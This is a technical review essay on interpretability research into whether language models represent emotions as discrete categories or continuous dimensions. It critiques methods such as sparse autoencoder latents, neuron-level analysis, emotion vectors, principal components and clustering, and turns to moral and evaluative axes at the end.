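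The interventions are better evidence. Miao and colleagues removed a latent's contribution in steps of 5%, measuring the error in the rebuilt object each time, for 848,000 combinations of latent and object. Shapes vanished and appeared elsewhere during the removal, whereas part of the object should have slid along the axis if the latent acted as a coordinate. The error usually changed little at first, then rose sharply and levelled off. The rise was most abrupt for the latents that mattered most to the reconstruction.

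So the later part of the network seems to respond to these latents somewhat like switches. A clustering test would not detect this kind of discreteness, because a network can respond abruptly to inputs that have no gaps between them. Miao and colleagues report two peaks in the distribution of how much of a latent they had to remove before the error jumped, but no clusters were reported in the positions themselves.

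The jumps could have other causes. Dora-VAE's output specifies whether each point in space is inside the object, so a gradual change inside the network can produce an abrupt change in the shape. Removing half of one latent and leaving the rest unchanged may also create a vector that no real point would have. Moving along a path between real positions would avoid this problem, and when Bhalla and colleagues moved activation vectors along the temperature curve in Llama, the output changed gradually.

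### Neurons with one main job

An SAE's latents belong to a second network, but a language model also has its own units. Many are neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Each neuron computes one number. Researchers adopted SAEs partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several works from 2026 dispute this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a feature set as SAE latents.

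Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the broadest case. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says these figures depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

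*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, examined a different Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

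*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports Anthropic research on what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama, for example, activates on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

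These findings answer one objection to discrete features, since neurons are part of the model and do not depend on an SAE's random seed. But they show that units have one main meaning, which does not imply that the data form clusters. For example, twelve neurons could each respond most strongly to a different temperature between freezing and boiling. Each neuron would have one main meaning and a short, accurate description, and none would represent two unrelated concepts, even though temperature is continuous.

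The tests are also too lenient to detect a boundary between similar emotions. Shone and Dunlap counted unrelated concepts, so they would probably not have penalised a neuron that covered both fear and anxiety. A frightened passage is much easier to recognise among random texts than among anxious ones.

Some of Cammarata's observations fit regions of a continuum at least as well as categories. In versions of an image model that varied 300-fold in size, small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Splitting therefore happens in a model's own neurons as well as in SAEs, and it increases with the model's size. Cammarata also describes how a neuron's range can grow during training, as when one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This looks more like a region expanding to its neighbours than a category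 with a fixed boundary.

A group of neurons can also represent a position that none of them represents alone, so it matters how many contribute to each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A model could have thousands of readable neurons and still represent fear as a position on a curve that many of them jointly describe.

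### Six emotions in seven models

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used sparse autoencoders to find out why models recognise some emotions better than others. They collected 9,870 texts labelled with an emotion by their writers, and had seven Gemma and Llama models complete the phrase "the emotion implied is" with anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust.

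For each emotion, they took the latents that were most active on its texts and set them to zero one at a time. They measured how much each change affected the model's score for the emotion's name, then kept the latents whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions. The table gives averages across models and SAE settings.

| Emotion | Number of latents | Average effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|
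| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that fear and surprise have concentrated representations and disgust has a diffuse one. Disgust and anger also overlapped more than any other pair of emotions. On average, they shared 12% of their combined latents, or about 12 of 99 for sets of average size. The average activity of the two sets correlated at 0.48 across texts. When the researchers copied the activity of the disgust latents from a disgusted text into a text about another emotion, the model often answered "anger".

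The latents influence the models' answers. In the last layers of Gemma-2-9B, removing an emotion's latents could change around 80% of previously correct answers. Learning a multiplier for each latent raised the average F1 score for disgust from 0.42 to 0.68.

However, this procedure would have produced six sets of latents whether or not the models have six emotion categories. It also excluded many texts that might fall between categories. In one of the four datasets, Shu and colleagues dropped every text with more than one emotion label. Another dataset, ISEAR, also contains reports of shame and guilt, which are not among the six emotions.

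The rule for selecting latents also made dimensions harder to detect. Shu and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's effects, scaled so that 0 means an effect on one emotion and 1 means equal effects on all six. A latent that affected only anger and disgust equally would score 0.39, while a latent for unpleasantness that affected anger, disgust, fear and sadness equally would score 0.77. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture with two components to the scores and kept the latents in the group with lower scores. They would probably have discarded a latent for valence at this step, before comparing the emotions. A mixture with two components also returns two groups even when selectivity varies continuously.

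The prompt also stops just before the emotion word, so latents near the end of the network may represent the word the model is about to produce. The effects did grow stronger in later layers. "Fear" and "disgust" are different words, so the model has to separate them by the final layer, however it represents the feelings. The concentration of fear in a few latents may therefore mean only that those latents strongly promote the word "fear".

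The overlap between disgust and anger is more informative because it appeared even though the selection rule favoured latents that separate emotions. It may partly reflect mixed emotions in the people who wrote the texts. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reports disgust may also have been angry, and a single label doesn't record this.

### Are there two kinds of joy?

Shu and colleagues also looked for structure within joy, disgust and sadness, the three more diffuse emotions. They used k-means to group texts by which latents were active, then read the most strongly activating texts in each group. In some models, joy split into one group about social or experiential pleasures and another about achievements or rewards. Disgust sometimes split into physical contamination and violations of social norms, with further divisions in larger models. The sadness groups mostly overlapped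 around the theme of loss.

Judging by the examples, the parts look more like regions than categories. In Gemma-2-2B, a national team's victory, winning a race and winning a video game were all in the experiential group, while in Llama-3.1-8B, watching one's team win the cup was in the achievement group. In Gemma, eating with bad manners was in the contamination group, although it breaks a social norm, and spitting in the street was in the norm violation group, although it involves a bodily fluid. These were among the most strongly activating texts, which should be the clearest cases.

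Grouping texts by their latents can also make a continuum look like clusters. Suppose joyful states are spread evenly along a 60° arc of a circle with radius 1. Two latents divide the arc, one at 15° and the other at 45°, and only one is active at a time.

| Pair of states | Distance in activation space | Codes | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29° and 31° | 0.03 | (0.97, 0) and (0, 0.97) | 1.37 |
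| 1° and 29° | 0.48 | (0.97, 0) and (0.97, 0) | 0 |

Nearly identical states get very different codes if they are on opposite sides of the border, while states at opposite ends of one latent's stretch get the same code. K-means would find two compact groups in these codes with a wide gap between them, and the gap would come entirely from the SAE. The effect is in the same direction but weaker when several latents overlap, as they usually do in real SAEs.

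A better test would use the original activation vectors. Researchers could use half of the texts to find the line between the two groups' centres, then project the other half onto it and look for a gap. The sample would need to include ambiguous cases such as spitting. Without such a test, the subtypes of joy and disgust are best understood as regions that some models' latents distinguish. The distinction may be useful even without a boundary, since getting into university and swimming with a friend do differ.

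### Starting from 26 labels, or from seven speaking styles

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar tools in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* but reached a more dimensional conclusion. For each of 26 emotion labels in English and Chinese, they chose up to ten closely associated words, such as "joyful" for joy, and collected all the latents that these words activated in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. On a two-dimensional map, words for the same emotion tended to lie together, but the boundaries between emotions were diffuse and overlapping. On a three-dimensional map of more words, valence and arousal changed gradually from one side to the other.

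Wu and colleagues' result may differ from Shu and colleagues' mainly because they chose different latents. Shu and colleagues kept latents that separated the labels, and found a set for each label. Wu and colleagues also kept latents that many emotions share, which are the most likely to carry valence and arousal. Both results could hold in the same model.

However, Wu and colleagues may have kept too many latents. Their English emotion space contained 8,249, about half of those in the Gemma SAE. Half of a general dictionary is unlikely to be specific to emotion, so the map may partly reflect other things the words have in common, such as grammar.

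The method that produced the three-dimensional map also took the emotion labels as input, so it would tend to place words with the same label together even if the activations separated them only weakly. This makes the reported correlations with valence and arousal hard to interpret. If the method had collapsed the words into 26 tight groups and placed the groups at random, the correlation with valence would typically be about 0.2, positive or negative. Yet in a significance test that treats 9,215 English words as independent, even a correlation of 0.04 would be significant. Latents also predict people's ratings of valence and arousal, which is stronger evidence that the dimensions are present, though such predictions can succeed with or without clusters.

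Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, studied a system in which a language model plans the speech before other networks turn it into sound. They trained a TopK SAE on 56,000 generated utterances, made from 400 texts each spoken by 20 voices in seven emotional styles, one of them neutral. Because the words were the same in every style, differences in vocabulary can't explain the results, though they might in the studies of written text.

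Du and colleagues found that each emotion was spread over several latents, some of which altered a particular quality of the sound, such as pitch or brightness. These parts are components that several emotions could share, since both fear and excitement can raise a voice's pitch. They are not subtypes of an emotion, as achievement might be of joy. This fits Russell's account of emotions as combinations of more general processes better than Ekman's account of separate emotion families.

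The study by Du and colleagues can't show whether emotional speech is clustered. The SAE's training data contained seven styles in equal numbers, with no intermediate cases by design, so a gap between anger and fear could come from the data. The method for choosing latents also favoured ones that switch on and off. Du and colleagues recorded whether a latent was active at any point in an utterance, then compared how often this happened in emotional and neutral speech. A latent for loudness that was active in every utterance, but twice as strongly in angry ones, would score zero.

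## What shape do emotion concepts have inside language models?

SAEs start with separate latents, so researchers who use them have to look for continuity afterwards. Other researchers start with the names of emotions. They average a model's activations over many texts about each emotion to get one emotion vector per name, then examine how the vectors lie relative to one another.

### Building 171 emotion vectors

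Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 paragraph-long stories in which a character feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The topics were the same for all emotions, so the vector for "afraid" is less likely to reflect only a setting such as a dark street.

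They then ran the stories through Claude and averaged the activation vectors from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If mₑ is the average over all stories about emotion e, and m is the average of mₑ over all 171 emotions, the emotion vector is

vₑ = mₑ − m.

To remove variation unrelated to emotion, they recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the directions that explained half the variance in those activations, and subtracted each emotion vector's component along those directions. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Adding the vectors to Claude's activations changes its behaviour, but that is a separate finding from how the vectors are arranged.

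Subtracting the overall average changes the angles between emotions. Suppose the raw averages for joy and sadness are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The effect is less extreme with 171 emotions, but the vectors still add to zero, so each one has a negative similarity to at least one other. Sofroniew and colleagues found negative similarities between emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness. Subtracting the mean guaranteed some negative similarities, but not that they would be between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

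### Families and axes in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues used k-means to sort the vectors into ten groups, which made intuitive sense. One contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration. This shows that similar emotions have similar vectors, but it doesn't show that there are ten families of emotion, because the researchers chose the number of groups.

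They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component accounted for about 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For 45 of the words, which people had rated in a study from the 1970s, the first component correlated with the human valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

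Claude's emotion vectors roughly reproduce Russell's circumplex. This did not surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who expect that a much simpler model of word meaning might give a similar picture. They treat the result as a sanity check on the vectors.

The two components together explain about 41% of the variance. If the vectors varied equally in all 170 dimensions available to them, any two would explain only about 1%, so the plane reflects real structure in the vectors. But it misses the other 59%. Fear and anger are neighbours on the circumplex, so the differences between them must lie largely in the other components.

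These percentages also depend on the list of words. Adding twenty more synonyms for "afraid" would increase the variance along the directions that distinguish fear from everything else, even though the model stayed the same.

### The same method on Gemma

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a base model that Google had trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt, topics and emotion words.

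The first three components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The first correlated with human valence at 0.72 and the second with human arousal at 0.67. With only 45 words to compare, the 95% intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal) and include Claude's values. So a model can have this broad arrangement without being trained as an assistant. But the third component explains nearly as much variance as the second, and the three together explain only 52%, so there is no natural reason to stop at two dimensions.

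The ten families were less stable. K-means begins from random starting points, and Hollowell ran it with 50 different seeds. The average adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.686, and the lowest was 0.467. The joy, anger and fear families reappeared most reliably, while words such as "embarrassed", "bored" and "infatuated" moved between families.

This would make sense if emotion vectors formed a gradient with some crowded regions. It could also happen if the vectors formed separate families but the number of families wasn't ten, because k-means would then have to split or merge real groups and might do so differently on each run.

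Hollowell also measured how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own family. The average was 76%, and the anger family scored highest. A family of four words about fatigue scored only 28%, but this reflects the family's size rather than a loose grouping. Each word has just three relatives, so the score could not have exceeded 30%.

The models may also differ. In the published plot for Claude, Hollowell noticed a gap between the most pleasant emotions and the rest, whereas Gemma's pleasant emotions formed a dense, graded cloud. The plot has only 45 words, so the gap may appear because the list lacks words for mildly pleasant states.

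### How much is already in the vocabulary?

A language model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token before its first layer runs. This vector doesn't depend on context, so "heart" has the same embedding in a story about fear as in a recipe. Hollowell built emotion vectors from averages of Gemma's embeddings over the same stories, without running any of the model's layers.

The embedding-based vectors already had much of the structure found at layer 31, the main layer in the study. The cosine similarity between "afraid" and "scared" was 0.960 in these vectors and 0.987 at layer 31. Their first component correlated with human valence at 0.48. When Hollowell sorted them into ten families, the result agreed with the families at layer 31 about as well as the two most dissimilar runs at that layer agreed with each other.

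Averages of embeddings ignore word order and context, so this structure can come only from which tokens the stories contain. Stories about being afraid and stories about being scared probably mention many of the same bodily sensations and events. Gemma learned the embeddings, so the structure isn't spurious, but a model could have this structure without inferring how any character feels.

Arousal was the exception. Its correlation with the second component rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31, so most of that axis depends on the layers' computation.

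### The second axis is less secure

Hollowell still did not count arousal as replicated, because an axis also had to stay stable across layers and across emotion sets of different sizes. In the first half of the model, the correlation between arousal and the second component changed sign from layer to layer. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component about two times out of three.

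Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a set of the same size in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, to build a vector for each emotion in three models. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component captured valence well, but no single component captured arousal.

The texts matter as well. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then ran both sets of stories through both models. On Apertus's stories, the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model. On Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Both models gave a clearer arousal axis on Gemma's stories, so the difference probably comes from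 the writing.

| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence and the first component | Arousal and one other component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

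The results in the last three rows are somewhat inflated because they are the best from many layers. The comparison for Llama also used the model's own ratings of the emotion words instead of people's.

Valence is not always easy to locate either. In Apertus, its correlation with the first component was near zero until about halfway through the model, then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked early, and with the stories written by Apertus it fell to almost zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the vectors hardly changed during that fall, so valence probably moved to other components rather than disappearing.

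Some evidence points to dominance, rather than arousal, as the second axis. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) studied sentences rewritten to express different emotions, and Hollowell describes the leading components it found as resembling valence and dominance. Dominance is close to the control dimension that Fontaine and colleagues ranked above arousal. Hollowell suggests testing whether Gemma's third component matches human ratings of dominance, but has not done so.

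### Why one study finds a circle and another a V

Sun and colleagues report that emotion vectors lie roughly on a circle in a plane whose axes represent valence and arousal. To find these axes, they asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words, then used regression to find the combination of principal components that best predicted each set of ratings. They plotted the emotions on the two axes and fitted a circle. In Llama, the emotions' positions along the axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

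The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because its positions are essentially the regression's own predictions. A regression that reproduces the ratings closely will also reproduce their shape, and the human circumplex was itself based on ratings of valence and arousal. With so few emotions, an ordinary regression on ten components would produce predictions that correlate with the ratings at about 0.6 even if the ratings were random. Sun and colleagues point out that the method does not strictly guarantee a circle, because their axes come from ratings of words while the vectors come from Reddit comments, but they used those same vectors to fit the axes.

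The arrangement's circularity can be measured by dividing the vectors' average distance from the fitted centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio was 4.08 for Llama 3.1-8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. A perfect ring would give an infinite ratio, and an evenly filled disc would give 2.83. So Llama's vectors leave the middle fairly empty, while Qwen3-14B's are no more ring-like than a filled disc.

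The axes are better tested on words that were not used to fit them. Across 44,728 English words, positions on Llama's valence axis correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, but the correlation for its arousal axis reached only 0.23. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions but found a V shape, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. They asked models to choose the emotion in each comment from a list, and kept the activation vectors from comments the model labelled correctly. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart from these vectors, and treated its accuracy on new examples as the distance between them. They used multidimensional scaling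 to turn the distances into a map. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32. They found a similar V in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Much of the disagreement comes from studies plotting different points. For example, suppose valence is the horizontal axis and arousal the vertical, with excitement at (0.8, 0.6), anger at (−0.8, 0.6), relief at (0.8, −0.6) and sadness at (−0.8, −0.6). These four points lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. With neutral at (0, 0) in place of relief, a line from excitement through neutral to anger forms a V, and sadness is the only point not on it.

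Sun and colleagues left the neutral label out of their plot, whereas Choi and Weber included it. Choi and Weber also dropped any emotion with fewer than 100 correctly labelled comments. This removed relief, one of the few calm and pleasant emotions in GoEmotions, for all three of their models. A circle needs calm, pleasant emotions, whereas in a V the strongly pleasant and unpleasant states must be highly activated.

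The distance measure may also make a straight line of emotions look bent. Suppose anger, neutral and joy lie on a line at 0, 6 and 12, and texts about each vary around those points with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier would separate neighbouring emotions with 99.9% accuracy, and anger from joy with 100% accuracy. If these accuracies are used as distances, the three emotions form an almost perfect equilateral triangle, with neutral at the point of a V. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so it understates how much farther apart the ends of the line are. Choi and Weber did find similar groupings, and a match with the human ratings, when they used cosine distances between average activations, which have no such ceiling in the middle of their range. But their measure of the match combines valence and arousal, so valence could account for most of the match.

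A similar caution applies to the finding that the geometry is diffuse. The participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that share the variance, was about 17 for Gemma. The maximum for 20 emotions is 19, which is reached when all the points are equally far apart. Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy in every layer, so most of the distances were close to equal and a high ratio was likely.

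Choi and Weber then checked for curvature with Isomap, a method that measures distance along chains of neighbouring points. Isomap gave a better one-dimensional map because it straightened the V into a sequence from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant, but it made almost no difference with two or more dimensions. They conclude that the space is only mildly curved and that methods based on straight directions remain a reasonable approximation.

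Hollowell's 171 vectors allow a rough comparison between a V and a circle. The correlation between the second component and the strength of valence, whether pleasant or unpleasant, would be 1 in a perfect V and 0 on an evenly filled circle. In Gemma 2 27B it was 0.24, closer to the circle, perhaps because the longer list includes many calm states such as "serene" and "depressed".

### Are narrow emotions nested in broad ones?

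Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models organize emotions in a tree, rather than a map. They gave models 5,000 short situations followed by "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words. Their rule makes "optimism" a child of "joy" if the model usually assigns a high probability to joy when it assigns one to optimism, but does the reverse less often. GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. In Llama 3.1 models, the trees grew deeper as size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, and their groupings resembled an emotion wheel based on human judgments.

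The direction of the links is hard to interpret because a word can look like a broad category just by being common. For two words a and b, let C be the product of their probabilities, summed over all situations. The rule divides C by a's total (the sum of its C values with every word, including itself) and by b's total. It makes b the parent if the first fraction is larger and exceeds a threshold. Since C is the same in both fractions, the parent is always the word with the larger total. Suppose a model gave "fear" a probability of 0.6 and "worry" 0.2 in every situation, and nothing to any other emotion word. The fractions would be 0.75 for worry and 0.25 for fear, so worry would become a child of fear even though the probabilities were the same in every situation.

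The groupings are more informative, because words that a model uses in different situations will not be linked. But groupings can appear without gaps between emotions, since words whose ranges overlap along a continuum will also be linked. When Llama 405B named the emotion in new scenarios, it chose the intended word only 15.2% of the time, but its word belonged to the correct one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. These errors are equally consistent with a tree and with a continuous space in which mistakes land on nearby words. The study examined the model's output probabilities, which may not have the same structure as its activations.

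### What averaging hides

The emotion-vector studies average over the texts for each named emotion before they measure any shape. Their results therefore describe how the centres of the categories are arranged, but provide little evidence about whether individual texts cluster around those centres.

Suppose a model places texts about threats evenly along a line from 0 to 3. People call the texts below 1 "uneasy", those from 1 to 2 "afraid" and the rest "terrified". The groups' average positions are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If the texts instead formed three tight clumps at those values, the averages would be the same, and so would the emotion vectors, the angles between them, their principal components and any families that k-means found among the vectors.

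Averaging also hides how much individual texts vary. Suppose the centres for fear and anxiety are 1 unit apart along some direction, while individual stories vary around each centre with a standard deviation of 5. Classifying stories by that direction would be right only about 54% of the time. But with 1,200 independent stories per emotion, each average would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the two average vectors would look clearly different.

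Averaging can create a hollow circle. If texts about each emotion range evenly in intensity from 0 to 1, and intensity is distance from the middle, the average for each emotion sits at 0.5. The averages then form a ring with nothing inside it, although the mildly emotional texts fill the middle.

The choice of words can cause the opposite mistake and make a continuum look like separate clusters. English has many words for fear, and their vectors will be close together whether or not a gap separates fear from similar emotions. When Hollowell ran ordinary documents through Gemma, 19 of the 20 passages that most strongly activated the "frightened" vector were also in the top 20 for "scared". The 171 vectors therefore represent far fewer than 171 distinct concepts.

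Averaging by label remains common. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built eight emotion vectors from 7,417 GoEmotions comments that had exactly one label. They subtracted the mean of the other seven emotions from each emotion's average. Excluding comments with several labels makes the vectors cleaner, but it also removes many of the texts most likely to fall between categories.

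Reichman and colleagues are a partial exception, since they found their axes from vectors for individual sentences. But they chose those sentences as clean, strongly polarised examples of each emotion. They also interpreted the axes from the order of the emotions' averages, and their two-dimensional plots show averages too. The study therefore shows that the leading axes do not depend on averaging first, but it does not show how individual cases are distributed along them.

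Hollowell calculated the correlation between the activations of each pair of emotion vectors across 831,703 tokens of ordinary text. These correlations matched the cosine similarities between the vectors, with an agreement of 0.907. But some of this agreement follows from algebra. If activation vectors varied equally in every direction, the correlation between readings along two vectors would equal their cosine similarity, no matter what the texts were about. Hollowell also did not test whether the tokens formed clusters.

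### Texts that fall between two emotions

Choi and Weber separately examined the activation vectors for comments that the models labelled incorrectly. These vectors lay much closer to the boundary between the emotion people chose and the one the model chose than the vectors for correctly classified comments did. This suggests that when a model labels a sad comment as angry, it doesn't represent it like any other angry comment. In early layers, the vectors for misclassified comments were slightly nearer to the human label, and in late layers they were slightly nearer to the model's answer.

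The training didn't guarantee this result, because Choi and Weber trained the boundary only on correct cases and measured distances on comments left out of the training. It suggests that the space between categories isn't empty. It also shows that the map of emotions was selective. The V describes only the comments that the models labelled correctly, which were about 19% for Gemma-2-9B, 14% for Mistral-7B and 21% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Many of the excluded comments may lie between its points.

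But a comment can be close to a boundary without being between two emotions. If joy is at (−3, 0) and anger is at (3, 0), with the boundary halfway between them, a comment at (0, 10) is exactly on the boundary but far from both emotions. It might express curiosity, or no emotion at all. Some of the human labels are probably also wrong or incomplete. A sarcastic comment could express both amusement and annoyance, although the dataset gives it one label.

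Real categories could still exist even if the misclassified comments are intermediate, because two noisy clusters will produce some cases in the middle, and a classifier will make most of its mistakes there. The test is whether texts become rarer between the centres and then more common again, which Choi and Weber did not measure. They used the distances to estimate when a model's answer was likely to be wrong.

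### A test on single passages

None of these studies directly tests whether the activations for individual passages show gaps between emotions. Such a test would need a large sample of ordinary text, not selected or balanced by emotion, that includes neutral, mild and mixed passages. Each passage should be short enough to express one state, and should contribute its own activation vector instead of being averaged with others.

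Most differences between passages have nothing to do with emotion, so clustering the full activation vectors would probably group them by topic or style. Researchers could first use emotion vectors from separate texts to select the relevant part of the space, so that labels help determine which part is analysed but not how passages are grouped. Researchers could then measure how densely the passages fill the space between, say, the centres for fear and anger, and compare the result with simulated data, as taxometric researchers do. Repeating the analysis on embeddings would show how much of any gap comes from vocabulary alone.

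The sample would have to be large. For each of the 171 emotions, Hollowell compared how strongly its vector responded to its own stories and to ordinary text. The typical difference was about two standard deviations of the responses to ordinary text, and for some emotions it was only about one. Even two groups of equal size would barely show separate peaks at that distance, and terrified passages make up far less than half of ordinary text. A single peak along one emotion vector would therefore be weak evidence that the emotion is not a distinct category. Researchers would need to combine several directions and use artificial clusters of realistic size to check that their method could detect a gap.

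Gradually changing a single text would also help. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose of the painkiller Tylenol a user reports taking. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. Testing many doses in between could show whether the activation rises steadily or jumps. A jump might only reflect the dose at which Tylenol becomes dangerous, so the tests should also vary quantities with no medical threshold, such as the distance between a hiker and a bear.

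## Do moral, political and truth-related concepts have the same shape?

Emotion vectors share a fairly reliable valence axis, but this axis doesn't capture much of what distinguishes one emotion from another. Words such as "cruel", "honest" and "dangerous" also evaluate what they describe. A model could represent all such concepts on one axis from bad to good, give each its own direction, or combine a shared axis with separate descriptive content.

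### An axis from bad to good

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for general evaluation in the embeddings of three Gemma 3 models. They built 28 axes, each from ten pairs of opposites. The good–bad axis, for example, averages differences such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "awful". They calculated where 301 words fell on each axis.

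Three principal components explained 40–55% of the variance in those positions. If the 28 axes were unrelated, three would explain about 11%. The first component ran from bad to good, like the main factor in Osgood's word ratings. The second ran from bland to colourful, whereas Osgood's second factor ran from weak to strong. The third resembled his activity factor.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found a similar structure inside two Llama models, using 360 words and 32 axes. Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions. But three components explained only a little over 45% of the variance in the axes' directions in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

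The two measures differ because the first also depends on how the words are spread. Suppose two axes have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and words vary three times as much along the direction the axes share as along the directions they don't. The words' positions on the two axes will then correlate at 0.69. Kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly can therefore look almost interchangeable when measured on a list of words, even if the model's directions for them are mostly different. The directions are the better guide to the geometry, and they suggest that evaluation is the largest thing these axes have in common, but that each axis also contains much else. Neither study tested whether good and bad words form separate clusters.

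### Several kinds of good

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish between different kinds of value, such as moral goodness and grammatical correctness. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammaticality were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B, but large closed models did not show the effect. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correctly written sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

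Immoral content lowered the grammar ratings, but bad grammar did not lower the morality ratings. A shared good–bad axis could still produce this asymmetry if moral and immoral acts differ far more along it than grammatical and ungrammatical sentences do, because grammar would then barely affect the morality ratings.

Cho and colleagues also built a difference-of-means vector for each kind of value. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical vectors correlated at 0.75. The overlap also appeared in versions of the models without post-training, so it probably comes from ordinary text, which uses "good" for all these kinds of value.

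Prices are harder to fit onto the same axis. When sentences mentioned cheap or expensive objects, their positions on the moral and price vectors correlated positively in Qwen's early layers but negatively (−0.80) in layer 17. A single evaluative axis with the same meaning in every layer would not produce that reversal.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. A rival theory holds that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. If models learn human moral concepts from text, we might expect them to have several moral directions under the first theory and one under the second.

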